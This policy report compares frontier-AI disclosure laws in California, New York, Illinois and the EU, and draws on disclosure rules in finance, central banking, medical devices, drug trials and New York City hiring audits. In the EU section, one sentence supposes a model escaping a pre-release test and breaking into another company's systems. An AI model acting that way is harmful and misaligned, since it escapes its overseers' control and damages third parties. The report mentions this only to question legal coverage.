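The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have made more results public than the version the legislature passed. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required large developers to publish on their own websites their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers could have chosen the schedule and redacted sensitive passages.

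That version also required more detail at release. Developers would have had to publish the results of risk assessments, including those by contracted third parties, instead of summaries. They would have had to state how much access those third parties had before release and what limits the developer had placed on what they could say about the findings. If a release posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it was going ahead.

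In September the legislature narrowed the bill. According to the committee's analysis, the changes since its earlier vote were meant to address the opposition's concerns. Among other things, lawmakers:

- took internal-use risk assessments out of public disclosure and made the summaries sent to OES confidential;
- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
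- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited some categories of critical incident to cases of actual harm.

LegiScan's log of the bill, *CA SB53*, dates the last Assembly amendment to September 5. The committee approved the amended bill six days later by 12 votes to 1. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press report, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

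The trade groups still objected, calling quarterly summaries unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from OES. Anthropic supported the bill and said its requirements, including the confidential summaries, formalised what it and many other frontier companies already did.

The legislature decided which results would be public and which confidential before any company could react to the law, so filing an internal-use summary with OES isn't evidence of displacement. The July bill would have given the public more information, but it was never in force, and before 2026 developers had no general duty to give this information to anyone.

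Where the line is drawn between public and confidential results could still displace testing and oversight later, by giving developers a reason to keep a model in-house. The July version would have weakened that reason by making internal-use assessments public as well.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

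The amendments brought New York's bill close to California's SB 53. The June version did not require a transparency report at release, according to the California committee's comparison, but its fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds the report and reduces the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful.

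New York and California use the same computing and revenue thresholds and allow redaction on the same grounds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports as identical. That is nearly right, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. If officials enforce the difference, developers should find it harder to keep their New York frameworks vague.

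New York gives developers less discretion over confidential filings. A developer can report on a schedule other than every three months only if the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. The office can share internal-use summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

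Both kinds of filing are exempt from New York's public-records law. The exemption for internal-use reports seems to contain a drafting error, because it cites section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send the reports is in section 1422.

Some confidential information may appear in the office's annual report, which starts in 2028. Besides anonymised incident data, the report must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as publishing it doesn't compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A determined office could use this clause to describe, without naming companies, what it has learned from internal-use summaries.

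New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. Officials will therefore know which companies are active even if those companies release nothing. But the act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer might also avoid it by keeping a model entirely out of the state.

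### What Illinois adds

Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026. It is the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), and the audits start a year later. The maximum fines match New York's.

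The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, copies most of California's rules on what to publish and what to file in confidence. It also requires summaries of test results to be machine-readable, which would make developers easier to compare. As in New York, incident reports are due within 72 hours, and the state must approve any unusual schedule for internal-use summaries.

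The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its publication and framework duties, but doesn't have to test the model. It gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, so it can see whether a redaction hides something the developer should have disclosed. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. For security, the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking.

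Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. State officials may not see more than the public does, because the audit provisions give the emergency management agency and the Attorney General a right to see the report only "with redactions". However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain some.

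Illinois also allows a developer to follow an approved federal rule in place of the act. The equivalent option in California and New York covers only incident reporting, while the Illinois option covers the whole act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard. A qualifying rule must include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits, and must address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the act. None of these conditions mentions publishing test results, so a federal regime that kept all results confidential might qualify, depending on how the agency reads "substantially equivalent".

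Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the states deliberately coordinated them. Because the laws are similar, a developer would gain little by moving a model from one of these states to another, but in all three it can avoid having to publish evaluation results by keeping the model internal.

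### Can officials check what they receive?

A confidential summary is more useful if officials can check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise. In return, they must disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify their claims. This is meant to give lawmakers better evidence about AI risks before they decide on stricter rules.

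As written, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives OES no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary, to question the people who wrote it or to test the model. The September amendments removed the audits that would have provided some of this verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list choices the state still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incoming incident information.

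*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the law holds developers to their own commitments but calls transparency alone insufficient. This criticism is stronger for the law's confidential filings than for its public disclosures. Anyone can check a system card for mistakes, but only a few officials read an internal-use summary, and they may lack the staff or technical knowledge to challenge it.

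### What the EU keeps confidential

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should write and publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement about publishing results. The EU's AI Act gives its regulator much more information than California law gives the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it gives the public less.

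The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and sets no revenue minimum. The European Commission can also designate models below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, using criteria such as their capabilities and number of users.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must therefore run some tests, which SB 53 does not require, but they still have considerable freedom to choose which ones.

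The results go into technical documentation, which the provider must give on request to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish them. It does require the provider to publish a summary of the content it used to train the model, but that summary doesn't reveal whether the model is dangerous.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework and, around the time they release each model with systemic risk, send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, evaluations and safeguards.

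Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken a safeguard if published. They don't have to publish a summary of the model report if the model is at least as safe as one already on the market that has been through the process. These rules give a provider several arguments for publishing little. Article 78 also obliges officials to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

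California's law may fill much of this gap. It requires a large developer that releases the same model in California and the EU to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk tests, which Europeans can read too. The gap matters most for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because the EU may receive detailed results for them while no American state requires the developer to publish any.

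Signatories to the code must also report incidents that SB 53 would not cover. They must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as theft of its weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

### Internal and research models in the EU

The Act's duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes a model that its provider uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion might cover a model that writes code for the provider's next model, but the case for excluding a model that helps run a service for customers would be weaker.

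Article 2 also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market too, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a model escapes from a pre-release test and breaks into another company's systems, lawyers could disagree about whether the test counts as real-world testing. The pre-market exemption ends at release, after which the provider has to document its evaluations as usual.

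The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers let an AI Office official who doubts a developer's result arrange a new test, which makes confidential reporting in the EU quite different from sending a summary to OES. But the public still depends on the Commission to notice problems and act on them.

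### The four laws compared

| Law | What triggers publication | Public content | Confidential content | Possible exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Release of a model above 10^26 operations by a developer with revenue above $500 million | Framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk tests and results | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Keep the model internal; stay below either threshold; redact; choose another reasonable schedule |
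| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same, for models with a link to New York | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same | Same, but the state must agree to the schedule |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from 2027; audits from 2028) | Same release trigger; audits are annual | Same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Same, plus any unredacted audit material the state obtains | Same as New York; possibly an approved federal rule |
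| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Placing a model on the EU market; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | Training-content summary; for signatories, summaries of frameworks and model reports where necessary | Technical documentation, evaluation results, full model reports and incident reports | Purely internal use or research; stay below the threshold, unless designated; cut the public summary; no quarterly schedule to change |

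## Did disclosure rules in other industries move activity out of public view?

The state and EU laws on AI testing leave developers several lawful ways to avoid publishing results, but the laws are too new for anyone to know how many developers will do so. Researchers have compared what people did before and after some older disclosure rules took effect. Small companies on the US stock market, central bankers, medical device makers and the researchers who run drug trials reacted quite differently from one another.

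### Small companies that left the OTC Bulletin Board

In the 1990s, brokers could quote a small American company's shares on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system for unlisted shares, even if the company filed no accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On January 4, 1999, after concern about fraud on the board, the SEC approved an "eligibility rule" that restricted the board to companies that reported their finances to the SEC or to a banking or insurance regulator. The rule applied immediately to newcomers and was phased in between July 1999 and June 2000 for companies already on the board.

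Enforcement was simple because brokers were responsible for it. According to a notice from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, brokers could not quote a company's shares on the OTC Bulletin Board unless its filings were up to date. But the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004) explains that companies removed from the board could still appear in another system, such as the Pink Sheets, which did not require SEC filings.

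Most of the companies that had not previously filed with the SEC accepted removal from the board. The share was 74% in an early version of the main study of the rule, as reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, and 76%, or more than 2,600 companies, in the published version. According to the early figures, 5,613 companies were on the board when the rule began, and only 1,920 of them (34%) still traded there in June 2001. The Pink Sheets roughly doubled, from about 3,000 securities to more than 6,000.

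The dot-com crash came in the same period, so some companies would have left the board anyway. But the rule required every non-filing company to file or leave, and it almost certainly caused most of these departures.

*Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) also examined the companies that stayed on the board. For those that had already been filing, share prices rose around the rule's key announcements, and the shares became permanently easier to trade. Bushee and Leuz interpret this as a sign that each company benefits when others on the board disclose, perhaps because the market's reputation improves. Shares in companies that started filing because of the rule also became easier to trade, but their prices fell around the announcements, which suggests that investors expected the costs of filing to exceed the benefits. Shares in companies forced off the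 board lost value and became harder to trade. The gains for existing filers are measured against companies on NASDAQ's small-company market, so they depend on that market being a fair comparison.

Trading moved to a less regulated place, but no published accounts disappeared, because the companies that left had not been filing any. In a 2006 law review article, *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?*, Molitor complained that the rule had swept potential fraud "under the rug", since investors could find out very little about companies in the Pink Sheets. *The Twilight Zone* (2017) found that shares were harder to trade and more prone to crashes in the Pink Sheets than on the Bulletin Board, and that both problems were worse still in the "Grey Market" below them. It attributes this to progressively weaker disclosure requirements.

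### Companies that stopped reporting

A company that stops filing accounts while its shares continue to trade is a closer parallel to an AI developer that stops publishing test results. Investors call this "going dark". *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) covers about 480 American companies that did so between 1998 and 2004. About 300 of them went dark in 2003 and 2004, soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened reporting rules in response to the Enron scandal.

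The timing suggests the act caused much of this. Departures came soon after it passed, and soon after later changes to the schedule for its most expensive requirement, which covered companies' internal financial controls. "Going private", where owners buy out the public shareholders and trading ends, did not rise similarly during the same years.

A company could stop filing public financial reports ("go dark") if it had fewer than 300 shareholders "of record", or fewer than 500 if it was very small. But a bank or broker holding shares for thousands of clients counted as a single shareholder of record, so a company with thousands of investors could qualify.

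Managers usually said they were going dark to save money. This was probably true for many, since companies that went dark tended to be small, in financial trouble and growing slowly. However, Leuz and colleagues also found that companies with weak governance and spare cash were more likely to go dark, and that few companies voluntarily posted information on their websites afterwards, even when it would have cost little. A company that only wanted to cut its legal and accounting bills could have kept posting this information. Share prices fell by about 10% on average when companies announced they were going dark. Investors may have partly been reacting to the decision as bad news about the business, but the fall was larger where insiders had more opportunity to exploit the lack of scrutiny.

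In 2021 the SEC largely stopped companies from avoiding disclosure through the Pink Sheets by requiring current public information for public quotes anywhere in the over-the-counter market. Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays*, followed more than 3,000 securities whose issuers had not been disclosing. About 800 issuers began disclosing. The rest ended up in an "Expert Market" whose quotes the public can't see, and the share of their securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from about 90% to less than 15%. The shares of companies that signalled they would comply rose by 19.5% relative to the market over three days, and even companies with no revenue gained.

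So roughly a quarter of the issuers complied, about the same share as in 1999, even though companies that didn't disclose now lost public quotes altogether. Bartlett and Honigsberg point out that insiders decide whether a company discloses and may not choose what is best for the other shareholders.

An AI developer's closest equivalent to moving to the Pink Sheets is keeping a model in-house. This costs much more in one respect, because a company in the Pink Sheets still runs its business as before, while an unreleased model brings in no customers. Annual accounts can be a heavy burden for a tiny company, but a developer with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford to write a transparency report, so small companies' efforts to escape accounting costs are weak evidence about frontier developers. The insiders who wanted less scrutiny are more relevant, since an AI developer's managers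 could have the same motive however rich the company is.

### Did publishing transcripts silence the Federal Reserve?

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the tapes were later erased and did not know that staff had kept typed transcripts. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed this in October 1993 under pressure from Congress. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings. Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

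The episode is unusually useful for research because the transcripts also cover years when members thought no outsider would ever read them. Researchers rarely have a record of what people said in private before a disclosure rule took effect.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested whether members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became more reluctant to disagree after the committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings. Formal votes would have shown little, because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. According to Meade's earlier article *The FOMC*, members disagreed with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals about 30% of the time in discussion, but dissented in only 7.5% of official votes. Meade and Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent after 1993. Their 2004 working paper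 reports an effect on discussions of both current interest rates and the committee's stated leaning on future ones. In an article for VoxEU, they added that prepared statements had replaced many of the off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions of earlier meetings, and that this may have reduced real deliberation.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) also found a benefit. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, using software that sorts speech into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. In the part of the meeting where members describe the economy, each member spoke about 9.5% more words on average and cited 53% more numbers. In the policy discussion that follows, members also spoke for longer but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions.

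A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because the economy changed over those eight years and because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation to build.

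Disclosure changed how newer members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee spoke in meetings. They used more data and covered more topics when describing the economy, which they could prepare for. But they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language when discussing policy, where they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal. To compare these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members discussed later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the extra conformity.

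Members also had a reason to settle disagreements before the meeting, in conversations that would not be transcribed. The FOMC broadly follows a federal open-meetings law that forbids the whole committee to meet in advance but does not prevent one-to-one conversations. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Transcripts of the committee's conference calls are also incomplete or missing.

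Private conversations were easier for the governors, who worked in the same buildings in Washington, than for the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the presidents, so private talks in Washington probably don't explain the changes they measured. But this can't show how much debate took place in private, or whether publication increased it. Meyer's account doesn't show whether it did either, since Greenspan may have made the same visits before 1993. The case therefore provides good evidence that publication changed what people said on the record, but no firm evidence that it moved the debate elsewhere.

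Existing AI laws are less intrusive than the FOMC's policy. They require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but not the arguments among the staff who wrote them. If a law made those arguments public, the Fed's experience suggests that staff, particularly junior staff, would bring more data and express fewer doubts. Staff could also take a difficult conversation off the record much more easily than the FOMC could, because no open-meetings law applies to a company's safety team.

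### The medical device reports that the FDA kept to itself

Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The FDA puts individual reports in a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems.

From the late 1990s, the FDA let some medical device manufacturers submit periodic summaries of problems it considered well understood. These summaries went into an internal database instead of MAUDE, its public database of device reports. The FDA called this alternative summary reporting, and it let staff spend less time on large numbers of similar reports.

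Jewett (2019), in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices*, an investigation for Kaiser Health News, found that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 to the internal database, which the public could not see. In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, received fewer than 100 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released the older data, which covered more than 5 million incidents going back to 1999.

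Jewett's investigation could show that reports had moved without using a comparison group, because the same kind of event was going into two databases and only one was public. However, a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, many of the malfunctions hurt nobody, and a raw count means little without knowing how often surgeons used the device.

In this case, an FDA exemption moved the information out of public view. Manufacturers had to apply for it, and some may have welcomed the privacy, but they were complying with the rules and the FDA could see their reports. The disclosure duty contributed indirectly, by producing so many reports that the FDA wanted a quicker way to handle them.

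Of the four cases, this one most resembles the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that California, New York and Illinois require. In both, an agency receives condensed information and outsiders can't check what it does with it. The AI laws are less likely to mislead, because they state openly that the summaries are confidential, while a surgeon who searched MAUDE for stapler failures could easily have taken a short list to mean that failures were rare. The risk of misleading people is greater with AI developers' incident reports, because readers of a state's annual summary won't know what it omits.

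The FDA could at least reverse its decision because, unlike the results of a deterred test, the reports existed.

### Clinical trials that had to name their goal in advance

A drug trial usually measures many outcomes, such as heart attacks, blood pressure and deaths. If researchers can choose which one to emphasise after seeing the data, they can often present a disappointing trial as a success. Registration makes this harder because researchers record in a public database, before the results are known, that the trial exists and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered in advance.

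Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

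Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. The share of trials comparing the treatment with a placebo had not changed, and trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely than others to report a benefit. About half of the later trials found an improvement in a heart-related measure other than the main one. Under the older practice, researchers might have presented those improvements as the main result.

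The study can't prove that registration caused the drop from 57% to 8%. It covers only 55 trials, and registration arrived at about the same time as other changes in reporting standards. Ordinary heart treatment had also improved, which may have left new drugs less room to help. Registration probably doesn't account for the whole drop, but one this large is hard to explain without some change in how researchers reported their results.

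The sample also provides little evidence about whether disclosure rules moved trials out of public view. A government agency paid for these trials and knew they existed, so researchers could not easily have hidden them. A company paying for its own trial would have had more opportunity to hide it.

Registration avoids much of the problem of strategic ignorance. It can still deter researchers from running a trial, but once they have registered one, they can't hide its existence if the result is bad. A developer's safety framework could have a similar effect if it listed the tests and defined what result would count as dangerous.

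AI tests are also much easier to run privately before registering them. A heart trial takes years and needs thousands of patients, so researchers can't complete one in private and register it only if they like the result. But a developer can run an automated benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and then announce that it plans to run the benchmark. Registration would therefore work better for slow and expensive evaluations, such as a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, or for tests that an outside evaluator keeps secret until the day they are run.

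### When did activity move?

Companies left the Bulletin Board in large numbers because they could move to the Pink Sheets, which already existed, were legal and let their shares continue to trade. Device makers needed the FDA's permission to use its internal database, but once they had it, they could send reports there in bulk. The FOMC had no second place to hold its formal meetings and votes, although members could still talk privately. After 2005, researchers who wanted to publish in a leading journal could not avoid registration.

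Whether companies or researchers could control what triggered disclosure also mattered. Companies that stopped reporting publicly benefited from a way of counting shareholders that bore little relation to how many people owned their shares. Researchers, by contrast, had to register a trial before they knew whether they would want to hide the result.

Companies left the Bulletin Board because they could not stay on it and ignore the disclosure rule, which was enforced about as strictly as such a rule can be. Where officials rarely check, as with US labour unions' financial reports, an organisation can break the rule without moving its activity elsewhere. If organisations can still move activity beyond the reach of an AI disclosure law, stricter enforcement could therefore increase displacement even as it reduces non-compliance.

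Frontier developers can avoid a disclosure duty and control whether their actions trigger it, but they would lose far more by avoiding it than a small company lost by moving to the Pink Sheets. Based on these cases, a disclosure duty is more likely to lead a developer to delay a release or keep a specialised research model in-house than to stop selling its main product.

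## What happened when New York City made employers publish AI bias audits?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to make companies publish independent tests of commercial AI software. The law, Local Law 144, covers hiring tools rather than frontier models, but it has been in force long enough for researchers to study how companies responded. They found that very few published an audit, but the reasons are much harder to determine.

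### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to fill jobs in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interprets that phrase to cover only cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's.

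Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the tool as well as on what the tool does. An employer that interviews only the fifty highest-scoring applicants falls under the law. Another employer could buy the same software, tell its recruiters to treat the score as one of several equal factors, and not have to publish anything.

The law requires employers to hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.7. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

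US employment regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.7 as long as it posts a summary of the audit on its website and notifies applicants that it uses the tool.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and points out that a discrimination case could cost an employer much more.

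### How many employers published an audit?

Wright and colleagues listed 568 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. They removed those far from New York and randomly chose 391 of the remaining 511. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching for audits and notices roughly as a job applicant might. The researchers then checked what the students had found.

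Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Cornell graduates mostly take professional jobs, so the figures may differ for shops or warehouses.

An employer with no audit on its website has not necessarily broken the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may:

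- not use an automated hiring tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the definition;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but keep it private to reduce its legal risk;
- have sent the notice to applicants by email or post;
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these would be violations, and outsiders can't tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had clearly complied but couldn't calculate a rate of non-compliance, because nobody knows how many employers should have published audits.

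Only 26 employers completed a follow-up survey, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. The last said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. One employer in the study posted an audit but argued in a long accompanying disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer search, which had found 44 reports containing 116 audits of individual tools by early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes some automation. Only 13 of the 25 reports found from 2023 had a successor in 2024. The other employers may have stopped using the tool or stopped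 publishing.

Software vendors published some of the reports, though the law doesn't require them to. They may have hoped a good audit would help them sell their tools. The law therefore also brought some tests it didn't require into public view.

### What auditors said about their clients

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law between July 2023 and January 2024. Most supported the law's aims but thought employers had too much freedom to decide whether it applied to them. One said the law's definition created "huge loopholes". Interviewees who knew how officials had drafted the law said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Civil society groups had asked the department to remove the words "substantially assist", but it kept them, as industry wanted.

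Clients often began by asking whether an audit was worth the money. Auditors also had to negotiate with lawyers over whether a tool fell under the law. Legal advice probably had the most effect on publication here, because an employer whose lawyer concludes that the tool is exempt needs neither an audit nor a notice.

The interviews also produced the most direct evidence of concealment. *Null Compliance* reports that several audit providers said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. The paper doesn't give the number of clients who did this.

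Employers with low impact ratios had a reason not to publish their audits. Plaintiffs or regulators could use a published audit as evidence of discrimination, and the fine for not posting it might be much smaller than the cost of losing a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues infer that lawyers may have advised employers that withholding the audit was less risky, but they don't cite an auditor or employer who described receiving such advice.

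The published results are consistent with employers withholding unfavourable audits. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in their sample, but auditors in the interviews thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, then removed it before the study began. The employer didn't reply when the researchers contacted it.

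But employers did publish some bad results. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two), so a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits. Employers may still have withheld the worst audits.

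An employer could also publish an audit that revealed little. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. If all of these applicants had belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if they had resembled the other applicants. A few auditors used invented data, in some cases randomly generated scores, which don't show how a tool treats real applicants.

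According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let auditors and employers leave out some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the choice. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give "stellar results".

### What state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance.

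The department had checked 32 companies and found one potential violation. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors checked the same companies and found 17. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. Complaints were unlikely to reveal these violations, since applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

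The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI does audits under the law, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026 to help build cases. That month the department also announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. In October it proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but describes no case brought under it.

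The legal risk of publishing a low ratio has also changed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. In December, New York State wrote the right to bring such claims into its human rights law, although National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that state courts already largely allowed them. A city employer that publishes a bad audit therefore has less to fear from federal regulators but could still face a claim under state law.

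### How much of the silence is displacement?

The law probably caused very little previously public auditing to become private. None of these studies describes an employer that published bias audits before the law and stopped because of it. Clients that bought audits and withheld them violated the law. The public didn't receive information it was legally owed, but that information had not been public before.

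The employer that removed its audit comes closest to moving a result out of public view, but it may have stopped using the tool in New York City and so no longer had to post anything. The employer that used automated tools only for jobs elsewhere lawfully avoided the duty. This resembles deterred testing, since the employer no longer needed an audit, but it had also stopped using the tools on the applicants the law was meant to protect.

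The most common reason employers didn't publish an audit is probably that they decided the law didn't apply to them. The law's definition makes this easy, auditors said it was common, and 23 of the 26 employers that completed the survey took that position. But the survey can't give a reliable proportion, because few employers replied and any employer hiding an audit had good reason not to. Some of the 23 may not have used any automated tool. Others may have misread the law, in which case their failure to publish was also a violation.

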